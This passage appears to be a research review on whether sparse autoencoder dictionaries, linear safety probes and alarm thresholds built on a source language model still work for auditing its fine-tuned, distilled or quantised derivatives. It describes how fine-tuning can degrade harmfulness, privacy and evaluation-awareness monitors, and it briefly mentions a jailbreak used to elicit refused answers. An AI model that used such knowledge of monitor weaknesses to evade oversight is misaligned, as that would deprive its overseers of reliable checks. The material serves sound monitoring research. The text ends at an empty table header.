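*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) adds the comparison an auditor needs, between the source model's dictionary and one trained from scratch on the pruned model. Across three kinds of activation in Gemma 2 2B, the source model's dictionary explained 1.6 to 11.9 points less of the variance than the new one. These gaps are similar to those for chat tuning on Mistral.

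### Fine-tunes for code and mathematics

Chat versions come from the original developers, but auditors will more often face specialist models made by others. Kutsyk and colleagues tested two such models from Hugging Face in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*: MetaMath-Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and a Gemma-2b model fine-tuned on Python code. They tested one layer per model, using existing public dictionaries and text from each dictionary's original training data.

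They first compared the raw activations of the two models in each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then measured reconstruction, again excluding the longest activations. Finally, they took about 1,000 features per pair, recorded how strongly each was active on the same tokens in both models, and correlated the two records.

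| | Gemma-2b | Python fine-tune | Mistral-7B | Mathematics fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the base model's activations | | 0.669 | | 0.965 |
| Active features | 54 | 85 | 83 | 90 |
| Increase in loss from the dictionary | 0.51 | 4.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Explained variance | 97% | −1,027% | 68% | 58% |
| Mean correlation of a feature with itself | | 0.39 | | 0.958 |

The mathematics model repeats the pattern from Kissane and colleagues' experiment, with nearly the same loss increase and ten points less explained variance. The mean feature correlation of 0.958 implies that most features still respond to the same tokens, which reconstruction cannot show, so their old descriptions probably still apply on this text.

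The dictionary was close to meaningless on the Python model. Nearly half its features had never fired on the base model's sample, and almost all of those fired weakly on the Python model. About 10% of the ordinary features still correlated above 0.8 with the same features on the base model, but Kutsyk and colleagues could not rule out noise. They also reported that the features' effects on the output were highly similar in the two models, but then corrected themselves because the similarity mainly showed that the model's final output matrix had changed little.

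The dictionary was built on Gemma's base model, but the coding model descends from the instruction-tuned version, as its name and the experiment's description both state. The dictionary's failure on the coding model therefore can't be attributed to the Python training, since Kissane and colleagues had already found that dictionaries fail between base and instruction-tuned models. A commenter who used to work at Google suggested another cause, that Google had distilled the base and instruction-tuned Gemma models separately from different teachers. Someone replied that the coding model is an ordinary fine-tune of the instruction-tuned version. The commenter's guess might still explain why Google's two models differ so much, but nobody in the exchange had evidence for it. To learn what the code training did, someone would have to build a dictionary on the instruction-tuned version and apply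 it to the coding model.

Kutsyk and colleagues suggest using the cosine similarity between activations to predict whether a dictionary will transfer. This is a reasonable hunch based on one success and one failure. A later experiment on Gemma 3 suggests that the measure is probably better at identifying dictionaries that won't transfer than at confirming those that will.

### High cosine, different features

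In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) made four derivatives of Gemma 3 1B IT. This source model was already instruction-tuned, and Google had trained the dictionaries on it. Chopra fine-tuned one derivative on logical inference, one on school mathematics and one on refusals of harmful requests, using 2,000 examples for each. The fourth was fine-tuned on 50 examples of tool calling. Chopra then ran held-out examples of each derivative's task through that derivative and the source model, and compared their raw activations and lists of feature strengths.

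| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

All entries are cosines, and the feature columns use the largest dictionary, with 262,144 features.

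Cosines of 0.96 and 0.557 are compatible because activations in one layer often share a large common component, which raises the cosine between any two of them. For example, (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) have a cosine of 100/104 = 0.96, but subtracting the shared (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are perpendicular. A dictionary that puts the common part in its constant, and has one feature for each of the other two coordinates, would describe the two activations with entirely different features. A cosine above 0.96 therefore doesn't show that a derivative has barely changed.

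The low feature cosines may overstate how much fine-tuning changed what the models represent. A large dictionary contains many similar features, so a small shift in an activation can switch one off and a similar one on. One could estimate this effect by adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning shift and measuring how far the feature cosine drops. Chopra did not run that control or measure reconstruction, so the dictionary may still have reconstructed the activations of all four derivatives well. The samples are also small, with 100 test examples per task except tool calling, which has 13.

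Chopra also concludes that refusal training changes the early layers most, because 30 features switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. These totals come from taking the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change. They therefore seem to reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which is weak evidence for a general claim about safety training.

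### Adjusting an inherited dictionary

The cost estimate for a thousand derivatives used token counts from Kissane and colleagues, who continued training their base dictionaries on the chat models, using 5 million tokens for Mistral and 2.5 million for Qwen. They kept the long activations in the data.

| Chat model, all tokens included | Dictionary | Active features | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
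|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Inherited, unchanged | 170 | 98.38% | 32.2% |
| | Inherited, adjusted | 86 | 98.75% | 65.4% |
| | New | 101 | 99.01% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Inherited, unchanged | 46 | 93.08% | −160.2% |
| | Inherited, adjusted | 28 | 96.06% | 74.2% |
| | New | 28 | 95.73% | 76.2% |

On Mistral, adjusting the dictionary closed about nine-tenths of the gap in explained variance between the unchanged dictionary and a new one, using 0.6% as many tokens. This was a first attempt with untuned settings. The experiment did not include Gemma 2B, the one model where the dictionary had failed outright, or test whether people could still interpret the adjusted features.

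When adjusting a dictionary improves the loss, part of the improvement may have nothing to do with the derivative. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) worked with dictionaries on unchanged models and, for the last 25 million tokens of training, trained them to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss that the dictionaries caused. Two other light corrections helped about as much, and combining them added little, which suggests that they all fix the same easily corrected error. A lower loss after this kind of adjustment therefore doesn't show that the dictionary now covers what fine-tuning changed.

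In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) checked the features after adjusting the dictionary. They put Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B through five rounds of training in which each model learned only from text written by its predecessor. Control models had the same amount of training on human text. The original dictionary fitted the self-trained models worse than the controls, and the gap grew over the rounds. In Gemma, the gap was small at an early layer and large at a late one. Adjusting the dictionary after each round closed most of the reconstruction gap.

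They then trained classifiers that could use only the one, two or five most helpful features. On Pythia, these classifiers still did worse than those in the control after adjustment, although classifiers using every feature did about as well as the control's. The information was still there, but it was no longer concentrated in a few features that a person could look up. Gemma showed no such lasting effect. Results were mixed on two further benchmarks that test the effect of deleting features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using either.

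Five rounds of this training do unusual damage: Pythia ended with 2.13 times the perplexity of its control, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Few public derivatives would be in such a state. The mechanism doesn't depend on the damage, though, and Gupte and colleagues give a short proof for a simplified dictionary without ReLU. Let the columns of W be perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the feature strengths are z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is WWᵀx. Now rotate the directions among themselves, replacing W by WQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The new reconstruction is

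WQQᵀWᵀx = WWᵀx,

exactly as before, but the feature strengths are now Qᵀz. With two features and a rotation of 45 degrees, an input that used to give (1, 0) gives about (0.71, 0.71) if the signs are chosen to be positive. A feature that used to be silent on that input now fires as strongly as the one with the right label.

In a real dictionary, the penalty on active features discourages such mixing, because two features active at 0.71 each incur a larger penalty than one active at 1. The proof shows only that two dictionaries can reconstruct equally well with different features, and the Pythia results suggest that something similar can happen in practice. An auditor who has adjusted a dictionary should therefore recheck the descriptions of any features that matter to the audit.

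### What the averages miss

Better reconstruction does not reliably make a dictionary more useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared dictionaries of base models with dictionaries of fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' dictionaries had much lower reconstruction error and used fewer features, but the base models' dictionaries were far better at detecting machine-written text.

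Refusal is a more serious example because safety auditors care about it. Researchers had found that in several chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested whether a dictionary for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat could rebuild that direction from a few features. A dictionary trained on the chat model itself, using text from the Pile, failed to do so. Its most relevant feature was coarse and steered refusals less well than the direction did. Dictionaries trained on chat data rebuilt the direction better and contained more useful refusal features.

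A dictionary's training text can matter as much as the model it was built on. A dictionary trained on the base model with web text may miss refusal because of both the model and the text, and training a new one on the fine-tuned model with the same web text fixes only the first problem. Using chat data does not fully solve the second. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried several ways of making dictionaries for chat models. All did about equally well, but they were still worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

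Loss recovered, like average reconstruction error, barely changes when the dictionary fails on one token in 10,000. If the reconstruction raised the loss on those tokens as much as deleting the layer would, the score on Mistral would fall from 98.85% to 98.84%. A test on 50,000 tokens would contain about five such tokens.

Explained variance does little better, because it reflects how large an error is, not how important it is. The long activations on Mistral came from 0.22% of tokens but lowered the average by 29 points. If the dictionary explained none of the variance for the same share of tokens with activations of normal length, the average would fall by about 0.13 points. The dictionary can therefore fail on a request for help with a weapon while barely changing the score, even though a line break can ruin it.

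A very poor average score, like the base dictionary's on Gemma 2B, is enough reason to reject or adjust an inherited dictionary. A good average shows that the dictionary fits the derivative on text similar to the test text, but it may still fit rare inputs poorly. The auditor can learn more by computing explained variance separately on harmful requests, refusals and whatever else the audit concerns, and comparing each score with the source model's on the same prompts. The auditor still has to know which inputs to try, a requirement that Wu and Che's second dictionary is meant to remove.

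## Whether a probe built on the source model still separates the cases

Two studies from 2026 tested inherited probes directly and got different results. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests lost almost no AUC when a base model became a distilled reasoning model or a chat model. Duan found that small adapters lowered a probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in nearly half the cases. An auditor with a new derivative therefore has to guess which result will apply to it.

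### Harmful requests on distilled and chat models

Tsatsos built probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, the version DeepSeek distilled from R1's output and the developer's instruction-tuned version. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts written to identify models that refuse too readily. It has 250 safe prompts that use alarming words in a harmless sense, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words in their harmful sense, such as "How can I kill a person?"

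The prompts fall into eight groups, and prompts within a group share vocabulary. Each probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, so it could not succeed by memorizing the test group's words. The table gives the average AUC over the eight rounds. A "new" probe is trained on the derivative itself, at the same layer and on the same prompts.

| Source model | Source | Distilled, inherited | Distilled, new | Chat, inherited | Chat, new |
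|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The inherited probes' performance differed from that on the source model by between −0.011 and +0.027. Tsatsos does not claim that the performance is equal. The confidence interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045, and all the intervals are somewhat too narrow because any two rounds share six of their seven training groups. A second test used 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a third-party benchmark. The probes performed worse on these prompts even on the source models (0.669 to 0.840), but using them on the fine-tuned models again changed their performance little,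 by between −0.015 and +0.053.

The refitted probes beat the inherited ones in all eight comparisons on XSTest, by 0.006 to 0.033. Safe and unsafe prompts had become slightly easier to tell apart in the derivatives, and the inherited probes missed part of that gain. The inherited probes still did about as well as they had on the source model.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested the probes on checkpoints trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had barely changed either (their cosine similarity with the base model's was at least 0.9998), so the run did not test whether a probe still works after larger changes.

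### Why a large rotation can cost little

The stability is surprising because the activations had changed considerably. Tsatsos defines a model's safety direction as its mean activation on unsafe prompts minus its mean activation on safe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30.5° to 35.1°, and instruction tuning by 17.1° to 33.6°.

A simple model predicts what such a rotation should cost. Suppose the activations of safe and unsafe prompts form two round Gaussian clouds with the same spread σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance d′σ apart. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other gives two bell curves of scores, d′σ apart. The score of a random unsafe prompt minus the score of a random safe one is then Gaussian with mean d′σ and spread σ√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

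AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the probe point at an angle θ to the line between the centres. Projecting onto the probe shrinks the distance between the centres to d′σ cos θ but leaves the spread at σ, because the clouds are round. The probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation, and

AUC = Φ(d′ cos θ/√2).

If a new probe would reach an AUC of 0.90 on a derivative model, then d′/√2 = 1.28. For an inherited probe 30° away from the new probe's direction, this value is multiplied by cos 30° = 0.87, which gives 1.11. Its AUC is therefore Φ(1.11) = 0.87, a loss of only 0.03. By the same calculation, the AUC would be 0.85 at 35° and 0.74 at 60°, and would fall to 0.50 only at 90°.

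This prediction compares the inherited probe with a new probe on the derivative. The inherited probe can lose even less relative to its performance on the source model. Suppose the two centres differ by (3, 0) in the source model and by (3, 2) in the derivative, with a spread of 1 in every direction. The direction between the centres has rotated by 34°, but the inherited probe reads only the first coordinate, where the centres are still 3 apart, so its AUC is unchanged. A new probe could also use the difference that fine-tuning added in the second coordinate. Along the new probe's direction the centres are 3.6 apart, so the inherited probe keeps 3/3.6 = 0.83 = cos 34° of that separation. Something like this would explain why, in the XSTest table, inherited probes hold steady and new probes do better.

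On the distilled models, the inherited probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation available to a new probe, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by cos θ. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe does not read. This can explain the excess only if prompts within each case vary more in some directions than in others. If prompts in the example vary twice as much along the second coordinate as along the first, the added difference of 2 counts as only 1 for a new probe. The new probe then gets a separation of √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, and the old probe keeps 95% of it. The finding that inherited probes kept more than predicted is tentative, since it rests on four averages (p = 0.035), and the instruction-tuned models did not show it.

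The angle of rotation was also a poor guide to which probes would lose AUC. AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the five rotations of more than 30°, and by +0.006 and +0.027 for the two smallest, of about 17°. Distillation rotated the safety direction about as far as most of the 38 control directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". An auditor who measures a 30° rotation knows that fine-tuning moved the activations, but still has to run labelled prompts through the derivative to find out whether the probe works.

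### Four monitors on quantised and adapter-tuned models

Duan built probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether the stakes are high, and whether it belongs to the safe or the unsafe half of XSTest. Duan then tested each probe on up to twelve updated versions of its model. Five were quantised in different ways. Three had rank-16 LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, refusals and removing personal information, and three more had the same adapters merged into the weights. The last had a refusal adapter trained on a 4-bit model (QLoRA).

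With six layers and five training subsamples per probe, this gives 2,520 cells, where each cell is one probe under one update. The plan was for 2,880, but the other 360 would have needed quantised versions of Gemma that were not publicly available.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
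| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, loaded beside the model | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, which is designed to preserve the model's outputs, does little harm here, with a drop of 0.05 or more in about 2% of the 840 cells. Merging an adapter made no difference, so the damage comes from the learned weights and not from how a user loads them.

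The averages conceal large differences between the four properties.

| Property | Median AUC on source | Median change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Safe or unsafe (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

These percentages include the quantised models, which account for only 16 of the 768 large drops. At least 344 of the 420 adapter cells for personal information (82%) must therefore have fallen by 0.05 or more, compared with at most 50 of 420 (12%) for XSTest.

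Duan offers two explanations for the weakness of the privacy probes. First, whether a text contains a phone number is a narrow, superficial property, which the model may represent along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Second, two of the seven adapter conditions retrained how the model handles this kind of text. But the refusal adapters left the XSTest probes mostly intact, so training a behaviour does not always weaken the related probe.

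The 2,520 cells are much weaker evidence than 2,520 independent tests would be. Five subsamples of the same training prompts give similar probes, and the merged adapters fail in nearly the same cells as the unmerged ones. The 1,680 adapter cells come from only eight derivatives, four trained on each of two models. Duan repeated the refusal adapter with three random seeds and found similar losses, which rules out one unlucky run. This does not show how adapters from other developers, trained with other data and learning rates, would behave.

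### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies nearly agree on XSTest, which both used. Duan's median loss on it was 0.005, well within the range that Tsatsos reports. Most of Duan's large drops came from properties that Tsatsos did not test.

A third experiment shows that XSTest probes are not always safe to inherit. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained ordinary XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then fine-tuned the model on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 AUC on average, and those on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost 0.080 to 0.098. Duan used the same 7B model, test prompts and six layers, and fine-tuned for a similar purpose, but found the XSTest probe to be the most robust in the study, whereas Bakker and Louizos found a clear failure. Details of the fine-tuning,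 such as the data and the learning rate, seem to matter as much as the property being probed.

The amount of training does not explain the pattern. DeepSeek's distillation used about 800,000 long samples and did less harm than an adapter trained on 256. The purpose of the training may matter more. Turning a base model into a chat or reasoning model seems to sharpen the distinction between safe and unsafe requests, as the new probes in the XSTest table suggest, and this can offset the harm from the rotation. Duan started from chat models where the distinction was already nearly perfect, at an AUC of 0.993, so further training had little room to improve it and could easily blur it. This explanation is a guess that fits the numbers, but neither study tested it.

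The two studies also presented prompts differently. Tsatsos gave every model raw text, even the chat models, so that source and derivative received identical tokens. A chat model may behave more like its base model without its template, which would make probes seem to transfer better than they do in normal use. Duan used the chat format and took the activation of the last token, just before the model begins its answer, where fine-tuning would be expected to change the most. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens, which should make a probe less sensitive to such changes. Token position made a difference in Duan's small check of 12 cells, where probes on the model's response lost 0.082 AUC and probes on the prompt lost only 0.030.

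Layer choice is a less likely explanation. Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best on the source model, while Duan used six fixed layers, some of them early. But when Tsatsos used the safety direction itself as a simpler probe at every layer of every network, the largest loss was 0.030. Duan's adapters did damage in most layers. Applying Duan's template and final-token reading to Tsatsos's twelve models would settle much of this with little effort.

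### What happens between the base model and the chat model

Checkpoints from the middle of post-training could show which step changes a probe's direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate probes for whether a model represents a prompt as a test, using Olmo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters at four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final reasoning model. The directions at the last three stages were almost identical, with cosines of 0.998 or more. Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger, or angles of about 44° and 34°. Under the round-cloud model, a probe reused across a 44° gap would fall from 0.90 to about 0.82, while one built after supervised fine-tuning and reused at later stages would lose almost nothing.

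*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar break in OLMo-2-7B with a different probe, which tests whether the model keeps track of obligations stated earlier in its text. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. At the same step, the model's failures to recall an obligation fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and they hardly changed later.

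If this holds generally, a probe built on a developer's supervised checkpoint is more likely to still separate the cases than one built on the base model. But adapters made by other people may disrupt the probe more than the developer's later training stages, and Duan's results suggest that many do.

A probe's accuracy can also stay level while the model gets worse. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports a run that trained an Olmo-3 base model on code by reinforcement learning alone. The model's recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, but the accuracy of probes refitted during the run showed no trend. A probe measures only what a model represents, and the model's use of that representation can change separately.

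Cosine similarity between refitted probes is indirect evidence of whether a frozen probe still separates the cases. A direct test would fit one probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to every later checkpoint. OLMo 3 7B would suit this test well because its developer released a checkpoint after each training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three lines of post-training that start from the same OLMo base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that uses reinforcement learning without any supervised stage.

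### Whether the signal is lost or only moved

When an inherited probe fails, either the derivative no longer separates the cases or it separates them along a different direction. Refitting the probe on the derivative can show which has happened. Duan refitted probes in 42 cells, and the median refit recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC. At that rate, a probe whose AUC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.72 would return to 0.848. In most cells, the derivative still separated the cases, but along a different direction from the old probe's.

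A refitted probe's success shows that the cases are separable in the derivative, but not that the old representation survived. All four of Duan's labels depend only on the prompt, and the derivative receives the same prompt as the source model, so it would be odd if no direction in several thousand dimensions separated the cases. The refitted probe may also rely on a different cue from the old one.

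If fine-tuning has only moved the activations, an auditor may be able to move them back without labels, a step called realignment. The auditor runs the same unlabelled text through both models and fits a map A that brings the derivative's activation x for each prompt close to the source model's. The old probe then scores Ax instead of x. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two coordinates, and fine-tuning swaps them, so that (3, 1) becomes (1, 3) and (2, 5) becomes (5, 2). The probe now reads the wrong number, but the auditor can see the swap from these pairs and undo it without knowing which prompts were harmful.

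Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, fitting one map for each model, update and layer on prompts outside the test set. In 105 cells, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111: 51 for personal information, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for XSTest. Control maps made from random rotations or mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse.

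Under the lenient definition used here, a cell counts as "repaired" if realignment recovers at least half of the lost AUC or brings the AUC above 0.70. A harmfulness probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 and came back to 0.90 would pass. Read literally, the second condition requires no improvement from a probe that never fell to 0.70, and the typical privacy probe had fallen only to just above 0.70. The realigned AUCs are much better than the criterion requires. Privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855 on the source model, and harmfulness probes 0.954 to 0.958, against 0.951. Duan describes these as the best label-free results. If that means the best of several maps, an auditor without labels could not have known which one to pick.

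When the label depends only on the prompt, an auditor who has the source model can get the same result more simply by running the prompt through that model and applying the original probe, with its original AUC. A perfect map would return the same activations. Realignment then saves the compute needed to run a second model, which matters for a monitor in constant use but hardly for a one-off audit. When the label depends on what the derivative does, the auditor needs the differences between the two models that a good map is fitted to remove. Duan's repair experiment does not cover this harder case.

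### Probes for what a model will not say

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) uses labels taken from the models' own answers. The questions were ones that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The answers didn't have to be true, because the aim was only to predict which number the model would give.

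Base models answer such questions readily. Shrivastava and Holtzman recorded activations from the base versions of two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B on the neutral sentence "This document describes" followed by the country or occupation. They fitted linear probes on these activations to predict the numbers that each base model gave when asked. They then applied the probes to the chat versions' activations and compared the predictions with the numbers that the chat models gave under a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around their refusals.

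For many attributes, the inherited probes predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. On the largest model, the probes trained on the chat model typically reached correlations of about 0.7. Inherited probes did much worse on some questions, especially those about political figures and invented names. In many of those cases the chat model's own probe did poorly too, so the problem was not specific to inherited probes. Shrivastava and Holtzman report each ordinary probe's result at the layer that scored best on the held-out data, which somewhat inflates the figures.

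Inherited probes are well suited to this use. Labels are easy to collect on the base model and hard to collect on a derivative that refuses, and the probe can show that the model still represents an answer it refuses to give. But the probes' success was uneven, and an auditor who had only the chat model's refusals would not know which probes to trust.

### Building the probe to last

Realignment repairs a probe after an update. Bakker and Louizos instead change what the probe reads, so that the update disturbs it less. They choose a few hundred example texts a₁, …, a_k as anchors and describe each new input x by its angles to them:

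rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ),

where g(x) strings together the activations from several layers. The probe sees the k angles and never the raw coordinates.

This design is mainly meant for moving probes between unrelated models, where ordinary probes fail. An ordinary probe carried from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length. Matching shapes are evidently not enough for a probe to transfer. An ordinary probe can work on a derivative because the derivative and its source model started from the same weights.

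Bakker and Louizos also tested anchored probes on the refusal fine-tunes of the two Qwen models.

| Average change in AUC | Ordinary probe | Anchored, six layers together | Anchored, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.033 to −0.042 | −0.040 to −0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.001 to −0.012 | −0.065 to −0.130 |

The six-layer version held up far better than ordinary probes. The anchors may account for only part of the gain, because using them with one layer at a time worsened results on the larger model. The comparison does not include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers together, which would show how much of the gain comes from combining layers. Recomputing the anchors' activations on the updated model did not reliably help. For an auditor, the method's practical drawback is that someone has to build the probe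 this way from the start.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Checking every probe on every derivative requires labels and computing time, so it would help to predict which probes are likely to fail. Duan trained standard statistical models to predict each cell's change in AUC from facts available before anyone runs the updated model: the kind of update, the property, the layer, the probe's AUC on the source model, and geometric measures such as the distance between the two classes. Duan compared these models with a lookup table of the average change in similar cells. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the same order.

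| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One of the two models | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The predictor is useful for deciding what to check first. When only 30% of the cells could be checked, ranking them by predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. The predictor helps least with a new source model, where it barely beats the lookup table. The experiment included only two models, so it could hardly have learned what varies between them. It also needs measured failures to learn from. Duan warns against using it to replace the checks.

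### How much of this is wording

A probe built on the source model may keep its AUC on the fine-tuned model and still be of little use. In *False Sense of Security* (2026), Wang and colleagues argue that probes for malicious requests mostly detect instructional phrasing and trigger words. According to Tsatsos's summary, they found that simple word-count classifiers performed as well as the probes and that both failed on new kinds of prompt.

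A text-only classifier doesn't use the model's activations, so its AUC is the same for every derivative. If a probe does no more than such a classifier, its stability across derivatives is unsurprising, and the auditor could have used the classifier instead. A test of inheritance therefore needs a text-only baseline on the same prompts.

Tsatsos compares the probes with a logistic regression on short sequences of characters. On XSTest the regression scored 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the source models, so there the probes were detecting much more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640. The probe on Qwen2.5-32B still led by 0.20, but the one on Llama-3.1-8B led by only 0.03, which is within the uncertainty. When ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, replaced the harmless prompts that sound harmful, every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998, so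 an auditor who tested only on that easy contrast would overrate the weaker probes.

Duan reports no text-only baseline for the four monitors. The privacy results suggest that a probe can be unstable even when the property it detects is visible in the wording. Personal information is the property most plainly visible in the text, yet adapters damaged its probes most. For that property, an auditor might do better with a program that searches the text for names and numbers, since fine-tuning the model can't affect the program.

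Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found the same weakness in many public safety datasets, where probes scored almost perfectly with as few as 32 labelled examples. Wu and Wei built harder data from pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a request for a printer that makes passable "twenty pound notes" becomes harmless when "stage money" replaces "twenty pound".

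On this data, good probes need many more labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe for harmful requests needed about 330 examples to reach an AUC of 0.85 and about 19,000 to reach 0.95. When the requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, 61,000 examples gave 0.85, and a million did not give 0.90. These were probes on base models, so the figures don't measure how well such probes transfer, but they do show how much work reusing a probe could save. Refitting a probe takes little compute if a few hundred prompts are enough, but at 19,000 prompts each, refitting for a thousand derivatives means running 19 million prompts. Checking whether an inherited probe still ranks the cases as it did would take only a few hundred prompts per derivative. Inheritance is therefore most useful for probes that detect more than wording, and Tsatsos's XSTest experiment is the main evidence so far that such probes can still work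 after fine-tuning.

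## Whether the alarm threshold survives fine-tuning

A probe can keep its AUC on a fine-tuned model and still flag far too many prompts, or almost none. Shire and Kim reused the same probes and thresholds across 16 public model updates. In 11 of their 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by more than half, while the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. An auditor with the right harmless prompts can usually correct the threshold with little effort.

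### How a shift in scores changes the alarm rate

Suppose the base model's scores on harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If fine-tuning raises every score by 1, the AUC stays the same, but the threshold is now 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the alarm flags 9.2% of harmless prompts.

The table adds harmful prompts with mean 3 and the same spread.

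| Change to every score | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Raised by 1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Lowered by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 0.98 | 6.0% | 93% |

When scores rise, the false-positive rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. Raising every score by 1 multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by about 5, a rate of 1% by about 9 and a rate of 0.1% by about 18.

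### Sixteen public updates

Each of Shire and Kim's tests used a linear probe for harmful prompts, at the layer where it worked best on the source model. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the source model, then applied the probe and threshold to the updated model. The prompts came from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two public collections labelled for harm. Because a few high scores determine such a threshold, they reshuffled the harmless prompts 1,000 times, each time using some to set the threshold and others to test it, and averaged the results.

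Phase 1 of the experiment covered seven updates, six from a base model to its chat version and one from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models. Two of the seven were tested on both collections, for a total of nine tests. Phase 2 covered nine updates, four new releases and five post-training steps, almost all of them to models that were already instruction-tuned. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine Phase 1 tests. In Phase 2, it at least doubled in two tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its old value in six.

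| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
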